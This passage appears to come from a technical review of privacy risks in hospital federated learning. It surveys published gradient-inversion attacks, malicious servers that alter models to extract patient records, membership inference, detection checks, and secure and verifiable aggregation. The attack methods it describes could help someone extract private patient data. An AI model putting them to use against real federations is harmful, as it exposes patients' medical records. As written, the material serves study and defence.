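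The first image reconstructions worked under narrow conditions. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe how these attacks improved. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel from batches of up to eight, but only with simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered a single high-resolution photograph, or small images from batches of up to 100. Yin and colleagues improved the high-resolution results in 2021 using batch normalisation statistics. These demonstrations mostly used the gradient from a single training step.

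Huang and colleagues found that the 2020 attack also relied on information that a combiner may not have, including the exact mean and spread that batch normalisation had calculated from the private batch. Without the mean and spread, the best version of the attack lost detail on a batch of 16 small photographs and produced nothing recognisable from a single high-resolution one. Shallow networks often have no batch normalisation, so this limitation doesn't protect them.

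The other was the label of each image. A combiner can work out the label of a single image from the update, much as the minus sign revealed the death in the example. When several images in a batch had the same label, a combiner using the methods available in 2021 could not work out how many did. This always happens when a hospital model has only two possible diagnoses and a batch has three or more patients, because at least two patients must share a diagnosis. In a test on 16 images, reconstruction was worse when the attacker had to work out the labels too.

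### Chest X-rays at nine simulated hospitals

The most detailed medical test is in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* by Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022). All of them worked at NVIDIA, which develops federated learning software.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues began by showing why earlier attacks would fail in an ordinary hospital federation. The statistics in batch normalisation change at every step of normal training, but earlier attacks on medical images relied on these statistics staying fixed. An attacker who uses the wrong statistics calculates the wrong update even for the right image, and the errors build up over several steps. In their test, the 2020 attack failed on a site that updated its statistics normally, even though the site had trained on only one X-ray.

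Their own attack also used the statistics. Hospitals normally return these running averages along with the weights, so the attack searched for images consistent with both. It started from an average of chest X-rays in another public collection instead of from noise.

They tested it on nine simulated sites that trained a network to distinguish patients with COVID-19 from healthy ones. Eight sites had 8, 32, 128 or 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image. Every site trained for one epoch per round, so each took between 1 and 128 local steps per round.

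The attack produced a recognisable copy of only the ninth site's X-ray, and an automatic comparison correctly matched the copy to the original. At the other eight sites, the reconstructions were on average less similar to the patients' X-rays than the generic starting image was. One of these sites took a single local step on one batch of eight images, so a batch of eight was enough to defeat the attack in this experiment. The pattern was the same with colour photographs of the retina.

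A separate test started with one image and added others. Putting more images into a single batch made the reconstruction worse. So did taking more steps with one image each, because the attacker had to estimate the statistics again at every step. A larger dataset therefore makes reconstruction harder, since a hospital with more patients must use bigger batches or take more steps per epoch.

Reconstructions from later rounds were sharper, and those from the eight larger sites began to look like real chest X-rays. None matched a patient in the training data. A realistic picture is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and an attacker without the originals might not know whether it showed a real patient.

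Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk, and that large datasets, large batches and many local steps make hospitals safer. Their results support this for their own attack on one type of network, but they did not test networks that outline tumours or attacks that use an image generator. A hospital could also end up in the ninth site's position by accident, for example by joining a round with only one new patient.

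### The case that reconstruction is unlikely

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) go further in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, arguing that reconstruction is improbable with modern image networks even when a hospital trains on one image at a time. Most of them work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, but most of their tests favored the attacker by using one image, one local step and known labels.

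They also strengthened the attack. The running averages in batch normalisation are typically nine parts old average and one part new batch. A combiner that knows the average before and after a single step can therefore calculate the batch's mean. If the average moves from 50 to 52, the batch mean was 70.

Withholding the running averages did not reliably stop this attack. Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found that withholding them stopped their own attack, and suggested FedBN, which keeps batch normalisation local, as a protection. Valadi and colleagues replaced the missing averages with ones calculated from other images. On one network, the attack with these replacements worked slightly better than the older method did with the real averages, although they chose the replacement that gave the best result.

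Even so, the attack recovered little from full-size photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Of five modern networks, only Swin-T revealed part of the picture. The others revealed at most a vague impression of its colours. Adding a second photograph to the batch reduced Swin-T's reconstruction to noise. Three object-detection networks also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way.

An attack may fail only because its search was poor, so Valadi and colleagues tested whether the match could guide a search to the true image. They moved in small steps from random noise to the true image, and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For the three object detectors, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons. A search starting from noise would therefore have had almost nothing to guide it towards the true image.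 The test did not work for the full-size photographs, because it gave the same result for networks that leaked and networks that did not. For those photographs, the only evidence is that the attacks failed on one target image.

The results also depended on small details of the network. With batches of 16 small photographs, the attack recovered recognisable content from one version of ResNet-18 but nothing meaningful from another that differed only in whether normalisation came before or after another operation. SwinV2-T, a successor to Swin-T, resisted the attack on full-size photographs, but the attack recovered accurate copies once the researchers had adapted the network to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

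Valadi and colleagues therefore say that their conclusion does not cover common medical set-ups, which often combine small networks with low-resolution images, and this is a large exception for hospitals. They also excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data. They studied only images, so their results provide little evidence about models trained on tables of patient records.

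Other researchers share their general view. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2024 review by Du, Hu and colleagues, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to Valadi and colleagues, it and another review from the same conference find gradient inversion far more limited in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied.

### Attacks built for many local steps

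Other recent work undermines the idea that many images and many local steps are enough protection. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack, *NL-SME*, for this situation. The combiner knows a hospital's weights at the start and end of local training but not in between. Older attacks compare the whole update with a gradient at the starting weights, which becomes a worse approximation as training moves the weights away from them. NL-SME searches for more representative weights near the line between the starting and final weights, and averages the gradients at two points there, without having to replay the hospital's training.

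In the main test, a participant trained on 50 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in batches of ten, for 100 or 250 steps. Xia and colleagues report average image quality on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into an approximate typical error per pixel, as a percentage of the full brightness range.

| Attack | Error after 100 steps | Error after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' 2020 method | 18% | 25% |
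| SME, a 2023 method for many steps | 8% | 12% |
| NL-SME | 5% | 6% |

NL-SME's reconstructions were best at 25 steps. They were worse at 5 steps, and they also got worse as the number rose from 25 to 250 and as the participant's dataset grew from 10 to 200 images.

*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) extends this idea by averaging gradients at seven points along a curve between the starting and final weights. On similar photographs, the attack had a typical error of about 5% after 100 steps and 7% after 250. Ghosh and Bhattacharya report a clear improvement over an earlier version of NL-SME, but in Xia and colleagues' own tests, the revised version did slightly better than this attack after 250 steps. Both groups recovered small images from long local training.

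Both groups tested attacks under conditions that helped the attacker. The networks were small, and Xia and colleagues' main tests also used random starting weights, plain gradient descent, fixed normalisation statistics and known labels. When Xia and colleagues attacked a network after 20 rounds of training, all six methods they compared did worse than at the start, but this test covered only one participant in one run.

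A small medical experiment used 20 CT images of 64 by 64 pixels and 40 local steps. NL-SME was again the best of six attacks, but its typical error was about 12%.

### Whether the test conditions explain the disagreement

The two sides attacked very different targets, as the table shows.

| Images behind the update | Local steps | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chest X-ray | 1 | Pretrained, statistics updating | Recognisable copy |
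| 8 to 512 chest X-rays | 1 to 128 | Pretrained, statistics updating | No identifiable patient |
| 1 full-size photograph | 1 | Five modern networks | Partial copy from one network |
| 2 full-size photographs | 1 | The most vulnerable of the five | Noise |
| 50 small photographs | 100 or 250 | Small and untrained, statistics fixed | Close copies |
| 20 small CT images | 40 | Small, statistics fixed | Rougher copies |

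The number of unknown pixel values cannot explain the difference, because it was about the same in both experiments. One full-size colour photograph contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and 50 small ones contain 153,600. Xia and colleagues recovered about that many values after 100 steps, while Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to do so after one step.

The network and its normalisation are more likely explanations. Valadi and colleagues found that adapting a network to small images could make it leak, and that fixing the batch statistics could make a resistant network vulnerable. Xia and colleagues' tests combined small images with fixed statistics. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has run the new attacks on a pretrained network with full-size scans and updating statistics.

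Having fewer possible labels also seems to help hospitals resist these attacks. Ghosh and Bhattacharya reduced the number of classes in the participant's data from 100 to 10, and every attack they compared worked less well. The number of independent patterns in the final layer's update is at most one less than the number of classes, so a model with two diagnoses gives an attacker at most one pattern there. Ghosh and Bhattacharya didn't test two classes, however, and other layers still carry information.

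The studies conflict more directly on when in training images are easiest to reconstruct. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got better reconstructions in later rounds and from pretrained networks, while Xia and colleagues got better ones at the start, with random weights. Their networks, images and attacks all differed, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. A combiner receives updates from every round, so it can attack whichever is easiest.

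The reassuring evidence also leaves out attacks that use image generators. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) used one to attack vision transformers, a newer type of image network, in which participants trained only a small set of added weights. Sending fewer weights should reveal less, and on its own the attack often put parts of the picture in the wrong places. They then had the server add trainable position information to every layer. On small photographs, this cut the typical error to about a third of its earlier level, mostly in tests with one image and one step.

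Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious because it announces the design before training and then follows the protocol. That description is generous, since the parts they add to the network make updates leak more. But hospitals might accept these parts without realising their effect on privacy, because the combiner's operator usually chooses the network and the paper reports that the added parts also improved the model's performance.

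Judging by the experiments, the attacks tested so far are unlikely to produce recognisable reconstructions when a large hospital trains a standard pretrained network on many full-size scans. The evidence is much less reassuring for small networks, low-resolution images and hospitals with only a few patients. Models that work directly on tables of patient records also deserve more attention, because their first layer often has the simple form that makes the ratio calculation possible.

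### Radiology reports and brain scans

The most alarming medical result from 2026 depends on a combiner that breaks the rules. Parampottupadam and colleagues trained a small language model across six simulated sites, using discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and chest X-ray reports. Their attack recovered between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly. Before sending out the model, the server had added a layer that separates the contributions a batch would normally blend, which made the attack possible.

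Large batches did not stop that attack. Parampottupadam and colleagues tested three ways of dividing words. With two of them, the share of sentences recovered exactly from discharge summaries fell only from about 42% to 37% as the batch grew from 64 to 256 pieces of text. The attack recovered only 9% to 18% of the distinct medical terms in a reference list, so many of the exact sentences may have been standard phrases. They describe their figures as an upper limit for a federation with no defences.

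In a test on brain scans, a combiner that did not alter the model was much less successful. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that turns MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. The federation had four centres with 79 patients in total. The researchers tried to reconstruct MRI slices from gradients and got only rough outlines of the head, with no identifiable detail.

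Raggio and colleagues' result is not an upper bound on the risk, although they call it one because they reduced the batch to a single slice, which favours the attacker. They used the 2019 attack, and newer methods might have recovered more. Hatamizadeh and colleagues had already shown that a later attack of this kind fails on networks with updating batch normalisation unless the attacker accounts for the changing statistics.

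### Recognising a patient without reconstructing the scan

An attacker can learn private information without recovering any part of an image. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. This requires already having the record, or one very like it, but the result can still reveal where the patient was treated and, in a federation for a single disease, the diagnosis.

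Raggio and colleagues tested this on the same brain scan federation. Their attack calculates the gradient that a candidate scan would produce and compares its direction with that of each hospital's update. If the directions match unusually well for one hospital, the scan was probably in that hospital's training data.

The membership inference attack succeeded at all four centres, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 (guessing would give 0.5). The same federation had seemed safe when the researchers tried and failed to reconstruct its scans. A failed reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of privacy, because membership inference only has to determine whether a record was in the training data.

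These figures may not apply to every hospital. Each centre had 14 to 29 patients and trained on about 70% of them, so each patient had a large influence on the update. Raggio and colleagues also do not specify where the scans from outside the training data came from. If those scans came from other centres, the attack may have partly recognised a centre's scanner instead of individual patients.

The researchers repeated the test with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the combiner see only the sum of the updates. The AUCs fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54, which they describe as near-random. Three are close to 0.5, but an attacker who reversed every answer at the centre with 0.23 would get 0.77. This may be chance, since there were so few patients, and a real attacker would first have to find out that the answers needed reversing. Still, the result does not show that nothing leaked.

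### What the other hospitals and the finished model's users can learn

The other hospitals also receive information, because each can compare the averages from successive rounds. Huang and colleagues point out that an honest-but-curious hospital could try gradient inversion on the returned model, even if encryption hid the individual updates from the server.

With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's weights from the average. In the earlier example with one weight, hospital A returned 7.2 and received an average of 8, so it could calculate that hospital B had returned 8.8. In a larger federation, a hospital that knows the weighting can subtract its own contribution, but it learns only the combined contribution of the others.

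Such a blend may give little protection if one hospital dominates it. Xia and colleagues mixed one participant's update with the average of four others, giving the first a weight of 75%, and NL-SME's typical error rose only from about 5% to 5.6%. They attacked the same small photographs and networks as before, so the result may not carry over to medical scans, but it suggests that the largest hospital's share matters as well as the number of hospitals.

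The finished model can also reveal who was in the training data, because networks tend to fit the patients they were trained on better than they fit other people. Suppose a model's loss is typically 0.1 for patients it trained on and 0.4 for everyone else. Someone who has a patient's record and finds that the model's loss on it is 0.05 has good reason to think the patient was in the training data. The risk grows when a network memorises individual records instead of learning patterns that hold for many patients.

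Pooled training has this problem too. Raggio and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Nasr and colleagues that federated models are not inherently more resistant to membership inference than centrally trained ones. Federated averaging adds the updates as a further source of information, and it does not by itself stop the final network from memorising its training data.

Researchers can also generate images from a trained network's weights alone. Hatamizadeh and colleagues distinguish this from gradient inversion because it uses what the weights encode about the whole dataset. An image generated this way can resemble the training data without being a copy of any patient's scan.

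Neither Hatamizadeh and colleagues nor Raggio and colleagues tested how much a finished model reveals to someone who lacks the hospitals' updates, so the risk from the published EXAM, brain tumour and German heart models has not been measured. Hiding updates from the combiner would not reduce this risk, since anyone who downloads a model gets its weights. The hospitals also cannot recall every copy if someone later finds a better attack.

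## Experiments with a combiner that breaks the rules

A malicious combiner, unlike an honest-but-curious one, can send hospitals a model designed to leak patient records. In simulations, such models have exposed exact records from batches far too large for most passive attacks. Hospitals can catch many of these models, but only if they check them before training.

A combiner can also return a wrong average, which damages the model rather than anyone's privacy. A hospital can spoil the average by sending a bad update, even when the combiner computes it correctly.

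### How an altered model singles out a patient

Suppose a hospital does not release any patient's blood pressure but will release the sum of the readings for any age group. Someone asks for the sum for all patients aged 60 or over, and then for all patients aged 61 or over. If only one patient is 60, the difference between the two sums is that patient's blood pressure, however large the groups are.

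A combiner can extract the same kind of difference from an update by altering the model. As the previous section explained, it can recover a patient's exact record from a neuron that no other patient in the batch activates. In ordinary training such neurons occur only by chance, but a combiner that sets the weights can create them. It can also set the thresholds of two neurons so that the groups of patients who activate them differ by one person, like the two age groups.

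Averaging protects much less in this situation. In a batch of 256, averaging divides the patient's contribution by 256 but does not mix it with anyone else's, so the combiner can scale it back up. A bigger batch makes it harder to isolate one patient, but the combiner can compensate with more neurons or more rounds.

Researchers usually assume that the combiner can alter the model but not the training program. If it could alter the program, it could make each hospital's computer send patient records, so hospitals need to check the program in any case.

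### The first demonstrations

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) added a layer to the front of a standard image network and recovered most of a batch of 64 full-size photographs almost perfectly from a single update. By their account, a leading passive attack of the time recovered 28% of a batch of 48, on a generous measure of success. In another test, they recovered one photograph exactly from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs, using a layer that enlarged the network by only about 1%.

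Two months later, *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a combiner could recover exact records by changing only the weights. The attack needed a small sample of similar data to prepare the weights. In convolutional networks, it also had to change the earlier layers so that they passed the image to the layer that leaks.

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) used hospitals as an example setting in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*. They changed only the network's last layer and used the fact that a hospital takes part in every round. Each round roughly halved the group of images that dominated the update, so isolating one image from 256 took about eight rounds on average. The combiner then had to reconstruct that image with a passive attack, which gives an approximate copy.

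| Attack | Change to the model | Records behind the update | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | Added layer | 64 photographs | Most, almost perfectly |
| Fowl and colleagues | Small added layer | 16,384 photographs | One, exactly |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Weights only | 100 photographs | More than 50%, exactly |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Weights only | 100 film reviews | More than 65%, exactly |
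| Wen and colleagues | Last layer's weights only | 256 photographs | One, approximately, after about 8 rounds |

The attack by Wen and colleagues exposes unusual patients first. The image with the most extreme value of some feature takes about eight rounds to isolate from among 256 images, but one in the middle takes roughly 256 times as many. That is about 2,000 rounds, far more than the 20 to 200 in most of the hospital federations described earlier. Wen and colleagues warn that the unusual patients, who are therefore most at risk, may belong to underrepresented groups.

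Most of these tests used one training step per round. Fowl and colleagues also divided their 64 photographs among eight local steps, and 70% of the reconstructions were still closest to the correct original. That version of the attack needed a modified layer, and the learning rate was only 0.0001, so the weights barely changed between steps.

Secure aggregation does not stop such attacks by itself, because the sum of several hospitals' updates looks to the combiner like one update from a larger batch. Fowl and colleagues point out that the combiner would still recover a record but would not know which hospital's update it came from, unless the record itself revealed this.

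### Records that the attacker can verify

An attacker can usually see whether a reconstructed photograph looks right, but cannot judge a row of laboratory values by eye. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this limited an earlier attack that Diana had helped to develop. After four rounds, the attack had recovered nearly 1,000 of a participant's 2,048 records, but the attacker could not distinguish them from about 430 false records that blended several people.

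Their new attack lets the combiner check whether it has recovered a record correctly. The combiner divides the participant's records into narrow slices, then repeats the measurement with different weights. If a slice contains one record, both measurements give the same result, whereas a blend of two or more records changes with the weights. The combiner sets aside the records it has verified and keeps dividing the remaining slices.

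Diana and colleagues tested the attack on census records from California, using a fully connected network that predicted income. The participant took one full-batch step per round. The attack had recovered all 2,048 records exactly within 11 rounds and verified them by round 12. It can recover the value being predicted as well as the inputs. The attacker needed to know only the possible range of each input beforehand.

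Local training gave some protection. The next table shows how many of 1,024 records the attack recovered after 30 rounds.

| Local epochs per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

With batches of 128, going from one local epoch to five cut the share recovered from 55% to 25%. Each local step shifts the weights, which blurs the boundaries between slices. For the same reason, bigger batches mostly helped the attacker, because they mean fewer steps per epoch. A hospital that chose large batches as a defence against a passive combiner could therefore make a malicious one's work easier. (The rise from 804 to 863 with batches of 512 does not fit this pattern, and Diana and colleagues do not explain it.)

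Local training also made the verification less reliable, and up to about a fifth of the records the attack reported were false. As in the test by Fowl and colleagues, the learning rate was only 0.0001. A higher rate would move the weights further and probably protect the records better.

The attack suits networks that hospitals train on tables of measurements, such as the small one that Wichmann and colleagues used to predict COVID-19 deaths. Image networks are harder to attack this way because their fully connected layers usually come last, after other layers have transformed the image. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) overcome this difficulty without changing the network's design. They recover the signals that enter a fully connected layer and then work backwards to the image, using the fact that natural images compress well. They tested the attack on images of skin lesions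 and of lung and colon cancer, among other data, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks on large batches.

### Whether a hospital can spot an altered model

Unlike passive attacks, these attacks send the hospital an altered model, which it could inspect before sending anything back. Diana and colleagues assume that participants use the model without checking it. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that participants who inspect it may expose the attack.

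Researchers who designed early attacks disagreed about how easy they would be to detect. Fowl and colleagues thought that even someone inspecting the weights would struggle to find their layer, since the combiner could shuffle its rows and add random ones. Boenisch and colleagues replied that the layer is easy to detect because it repeats the same weights many times. Any hospital that knows the agreed design should also notice an added layer.

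The most direct evidence comes from Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They developed three checks that a participant can run alone:

- It looks for suspicious patterns in the weights, such as many neurons that all calculate the same thing.
- It compares the new model's loss on its own records with that of the last model it trained. A model altered to steal data often becomes much worse at its official task.
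- It compares the sizes of the gradients from the same two models, because one type of attack makes them collapse.

Researchers tested the checks on four attacks, all published in 2024 or 2025 and designed to leave the network's architecture unchanged. In simulations with 10 and with 100 participants, the checks detected the altered model in every attack round. A participant could then refuse to train, so it would never send the update that would expose its data.

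False alarms were rare in most tests, but in two of the ten-participant tests the checks rejected 34% and 24% of honest models. Less sensitive settings cut these rates to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack. At 4%, each hospital would still have about eight false alarms in a 200-round federation, and someone would have to investigate each one. The three checks together took about 12 to 32 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, depending on the network. Two of them take longer for hospitals with more patients.

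These results cover known attacks on small public image collections, with no medical scans or tables of patient records. Carletti and colleagues also designed the checks after studying the attacks. The attack in *No More Guessing* came later, but the first check would very probably catch its published form, because the attack gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to disguise the pattern.

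One research team had already proposed a measure for detecting altered models, then designed its own attack, one of the four, to pass it. Carletti and colleagues caught that attack by other means. They expect future attackers to need a model that behaves consistently with the previous round's, which is harder but has not been proven impossible.

### A combiner that returns the wrong average

None of these checks shows whether the combiner has averaged the weights correctly. In the first section's example, hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 patients returned 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 for one weight, and the correct average was 0.56. Leaving out the smallest hospital would change the average to 0.60, and entering its record count as 1,000 instead of 100 would change it to 0.39. A dishonest combiner could return any number.

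A hospital working alone can catch only large errors. It can test the returned model on its own patients and look for a sudden loss of accuracy. It can also subtract its own contribution to infer what the others sent. For the smallest hospital, a result of 0.56 implies that the other two averaged 0.60, while a result of 0.60 implies 0.64. Both are plausible, so the hospital can't tell that the combiner left it out.

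The hospitals could instead send each other all their updates and repeat the calculation. This would be an exact check and take fairly little work for a handful of members, but each hospital could then study the others' updates.

Verifiable aggregation provides the check without the disclosure. Each hospital first multiplies its weight by its number of patients, which gives 300, 240 and 20 in the example. It then publishes a fingerprint of the result, calculated so that multiplying the fingerprints gives the fingerprint of the sum. As a toy version, let the fingerprint of a number x be 2ˣ:

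2³⁰⁰ × 2²⁴⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁵⁶⁰

The combiner announces a total of 560, and every hospital can confirm that it matches the fingerprints. If the combiner leaves out the smallest hospital and announces 540, the total doesn't match. The hospitals can fingerprint their patient numbers in the same way to confirm the total of 1,000, so the correct average is 560/1,000.

Anyone could work out 300 from 2³⁰⁰, so real systems use a form of arithmetic in which recovering the exponent is infeasible. Each hospital also mixes in a secret random number, which prevents others from testing guesses, and signs its fingerprint so that the combiner cannot forge one. The proof covers only the addition, so a hospital that submits a bad update or lies about its number of patients still passes.

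Verifying the average also helps protect patients. In federated averaging, the model that the combiner sends out should be the previous round's average. If hospitals verify that average and refuse to train anything else, the combiner cannot substitute an altered model after the first round unless it also controls a hospital. For the first round, the hospitals can agree on the network's design and starting weights among themselves.

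Fingerprinting requires extra computing for every weight in every round. If one fingerprint took 50 microseconds, a single processor core would need about eight minutes per round for a network with ten million weights. Hospitals can divide this work among many cores, and some schemes fingerprint many weights at once. The hospitals must also round their weights so they can treat them as whole numbers, which loses a little precision.

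### An honest combiner and a bad update

If three hospitals of equal size send updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 for one weight, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 0.12. If the third hospital's software misplaces the decimal point and sends 14 instead, the mean rises to 4.74 but the median is still 0.12.

Someone could also send a bad update on purpose, which is called poisoning. Plain federated averaging has no defence against faulty or poisoned updates. It also gives the most influence to the hospital that reports the most patients, so a fault or an intruder there does the most harm.

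In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, Badidi and Elharrouss simulated 100 sites, ten of which trained in each round, to measure the damage attackers caused. The attackers reversed their updates and made them five times as large. The tasks were to classify small photographs and to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The table gives the final accuracy.

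| Averaging rule | Photographs, no attackers | Photographs, 30% attackers | Text, no attackers | Text, 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 38.9% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 8.9% |
| Median | 38.6% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 21.6% |
| Trust score | 38.9% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 20.7% |

When 30% of the sites were attackers, federated averaging scored below the 10% expected from random guessing on the photographs. FedProx, which adds a penalty against client drift, gave identical results, so it provided no protection. The median preserved most of the accuracy but lowered accuracy on the text by three points even when every site was honest. All the scores are low because the model was very simple, and the attack was crude, so the results are weak evidence about subtle poisoning of a medical network.

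The trust score is Badidi and Elharrouss's own method. It reduces a site's influence if its update points in a different direction from the median of all the updates, the size of its updates changes abruptly, or its mix of labels is unusual. By the end of training on the photographs with 30% attackers, honest sites had an average score of 0.64, not much higher than the attackers' 0.54. Without a limit on the size of each update, accuracy with 20% attackers fell from 36.0% to 29.9%.

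### When the outlier is a hospital with unusual patients

Suppose the third hospital treats children, and 0.90 is the correct update for its patients. The median of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.90 is 0.12, the same as when the third hospital sent 14 by mistake. The rule cannot distinguish a fault from a real difference, so the children have almost no influence on the model. This defeats one purpose of the federation, which was to include patients the other hospitals rarely see.

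The trust score penalises such hospitals directly. If 10% of patients across the federation have a disease but 60% do at a specialist centre, the centre's score for its mix of labels falls from 1 to about 0.43. That score counts for only 15% of the total, but the centre may well also lose points on agreement with the median, which counts for 65%. The hospitals also have to report their mix of labels, which discloses more about their patients.

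A median can withstand bad updates only while fewer than half of the hospitals send them, so a small federation of five can tolerate at most two such hospitals. It may also miss faults that leave an update looking ordinary, which might include annotation errors like those at Site 48 in the brain tumour federation.

Bad updates can also threaten privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a participant that alters its own updates to reconstruct other participants' data. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way. Robust averaging and privacy measures could both fail against this attack, and sometimes made the leak worse.

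### Inspecting updates or hiding them

The combiner normally needs each hospital's individual update to take a median, but secure aggregation hides those updates. In the example with the misplaced decimal point, the combiner could work out only that the three updates add up to 14.22. Three hospitals that each sent 4.74 would produce the same total, so the combiner could not find the median or identify the hospital that made the mistake.

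Wen and colleagues considered using the median to defend against their own attack, but wrote that it was unclear whether participants could calculate it under secure aggregation. They also suspected that a malicious combiner could alter the model to make the targeted patient's value the median. Badidi and Elharrouss present their trust score as a complement to secure aggregation, but leave combining the two to future work. The published score compares each site's update with the median, so it cannot work if the combiner sees only the sum of the updates.

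Hospitals can limit the damage without showing anyone their updates. Suppose they agree that no update may exceed 0.5, and each hospital attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. The faulty hospital can then send at most 0.5, and the mean is 0.24 instead of 4.74. But the limit does not identify the faulty hospital, and it would also cut the children's hospital's correct update from 0.90 to 0.5.

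The combiner could look for the hospital at fault by repeating the round without one hospital and checking whether the model improves. But if the other two hospitals send the same updates again, the total falls from 14.22 to 0.22, and the difference reveals that the excluded hospital sent 14.

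## Protocols that reduce trust in the combiner

Several protocols let hospitals depend less on the combiner, but each makes them depend more on another party. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide individual updates from the combiner, which needs only the sum of the hospitals' weights to calculate the average. Trusted execution environments hide the updates from the server's owner. Swarm learning and peer-to-peer training have no permanent combiner.

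### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation disguises each hospital's numbers so that the combiner can read only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a protocol for mobile phones that many later versions build on.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 8 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a mask, a number kept secret from the combiner. A and B choose 7, A and C choose −3, and B and C choose 4. Within each pair, the hospital whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it.

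| Hospital | Value | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 7 − 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 − 7 + 4 | −1 |
| C | 8 | 8 + 3 − 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 15 | | 15 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the combiner gets the correct total of 15. For a patient-weighted average, each hospital multiplies its model weights by its number of patients before masking them.

Masks this small would reveal the rough size of each value. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If a mask is equally likely to be any number on the clock, the masked value is too, whatever the hospital's real value was. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses a clock with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) positions. As with fingerprinting, the hospitals first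 round their weights to whole numbers.

A network may have millions of weights, so each pair of hospitals generates its masks from a single shared secret. Each hospital publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key. Two hospitals can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret number, which the combiner cannot work out even if it passed the public keys along. Both then feed this number into the same random-number generator, which produces a mask for every weight. A combiner that substituted its own public keys could learn the masks, so the hospitals have to check that the keys are genuine, which is easier for a few named hospitals than for millions of phones.

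The amount of computation is also less of a problem for hospitals. In the 2017 protocol, each participant's work grows in proportion to the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a successor in which this work grows much more slowly, but twenty hospitals form only 190 pairs, so they have little need for the successor.

### When a hospital drops out

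Suppose C goes offline after agreeing on its masks but before sending its number. The combiner has 9 from A and −1 from B, which add up to 8, but the true sum for A and B is 7. The extra 1 comes from the masks that A and B share with C (−3 and 4), which no longer cancel.

To prepare for this, each hospital splits its private key into shares at the start of the round and gives one share to each of the others. Any group of at least a chosen size can rebuild the key from its shares, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. When C disappears, A and B send the combiner their shares of C's key. The combiner rebuilds the key, recalculates the two masks, and subtracts 1 to get 7.

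This repair would expose C's real value if C were only slow. The combiner now knows both of C's masks, so if C's 7 arrived late, the combiner could calculate 7 − 3 + 4 = 8, which is C's real value. As *SAFELearning* (2021) explains, each participant therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody. If C's extra mask is 20, C sends 27, and the combiner can calculate only 27 − 3 + 4 = 28.

The hospitals also split the secret behind each second mask into shares. If a hospital reports on time, the others release their shares of its second mask so the combiner can remove that mask from the total. If a hospital drops out, they release their shares of its key instead, but they must never release both sets of shares for the same hospital.

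Protection against dropouts weakens protection against collusion. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the 2017 protocol tolerates D dropouts and T colluding participants out of N as long as N − D is greater than T. Five hospitals could plan for one dropout and three colluders, or two dropouts and two colluders. Hospital computers are fairly reliable, so a federation can favour protection against collusion.

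### What the sum gives away

When only two hospitals take part, secure aggregation does not stop either from working out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso note in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) that the protocol cannot protect a participant whose only partner is the attacker.

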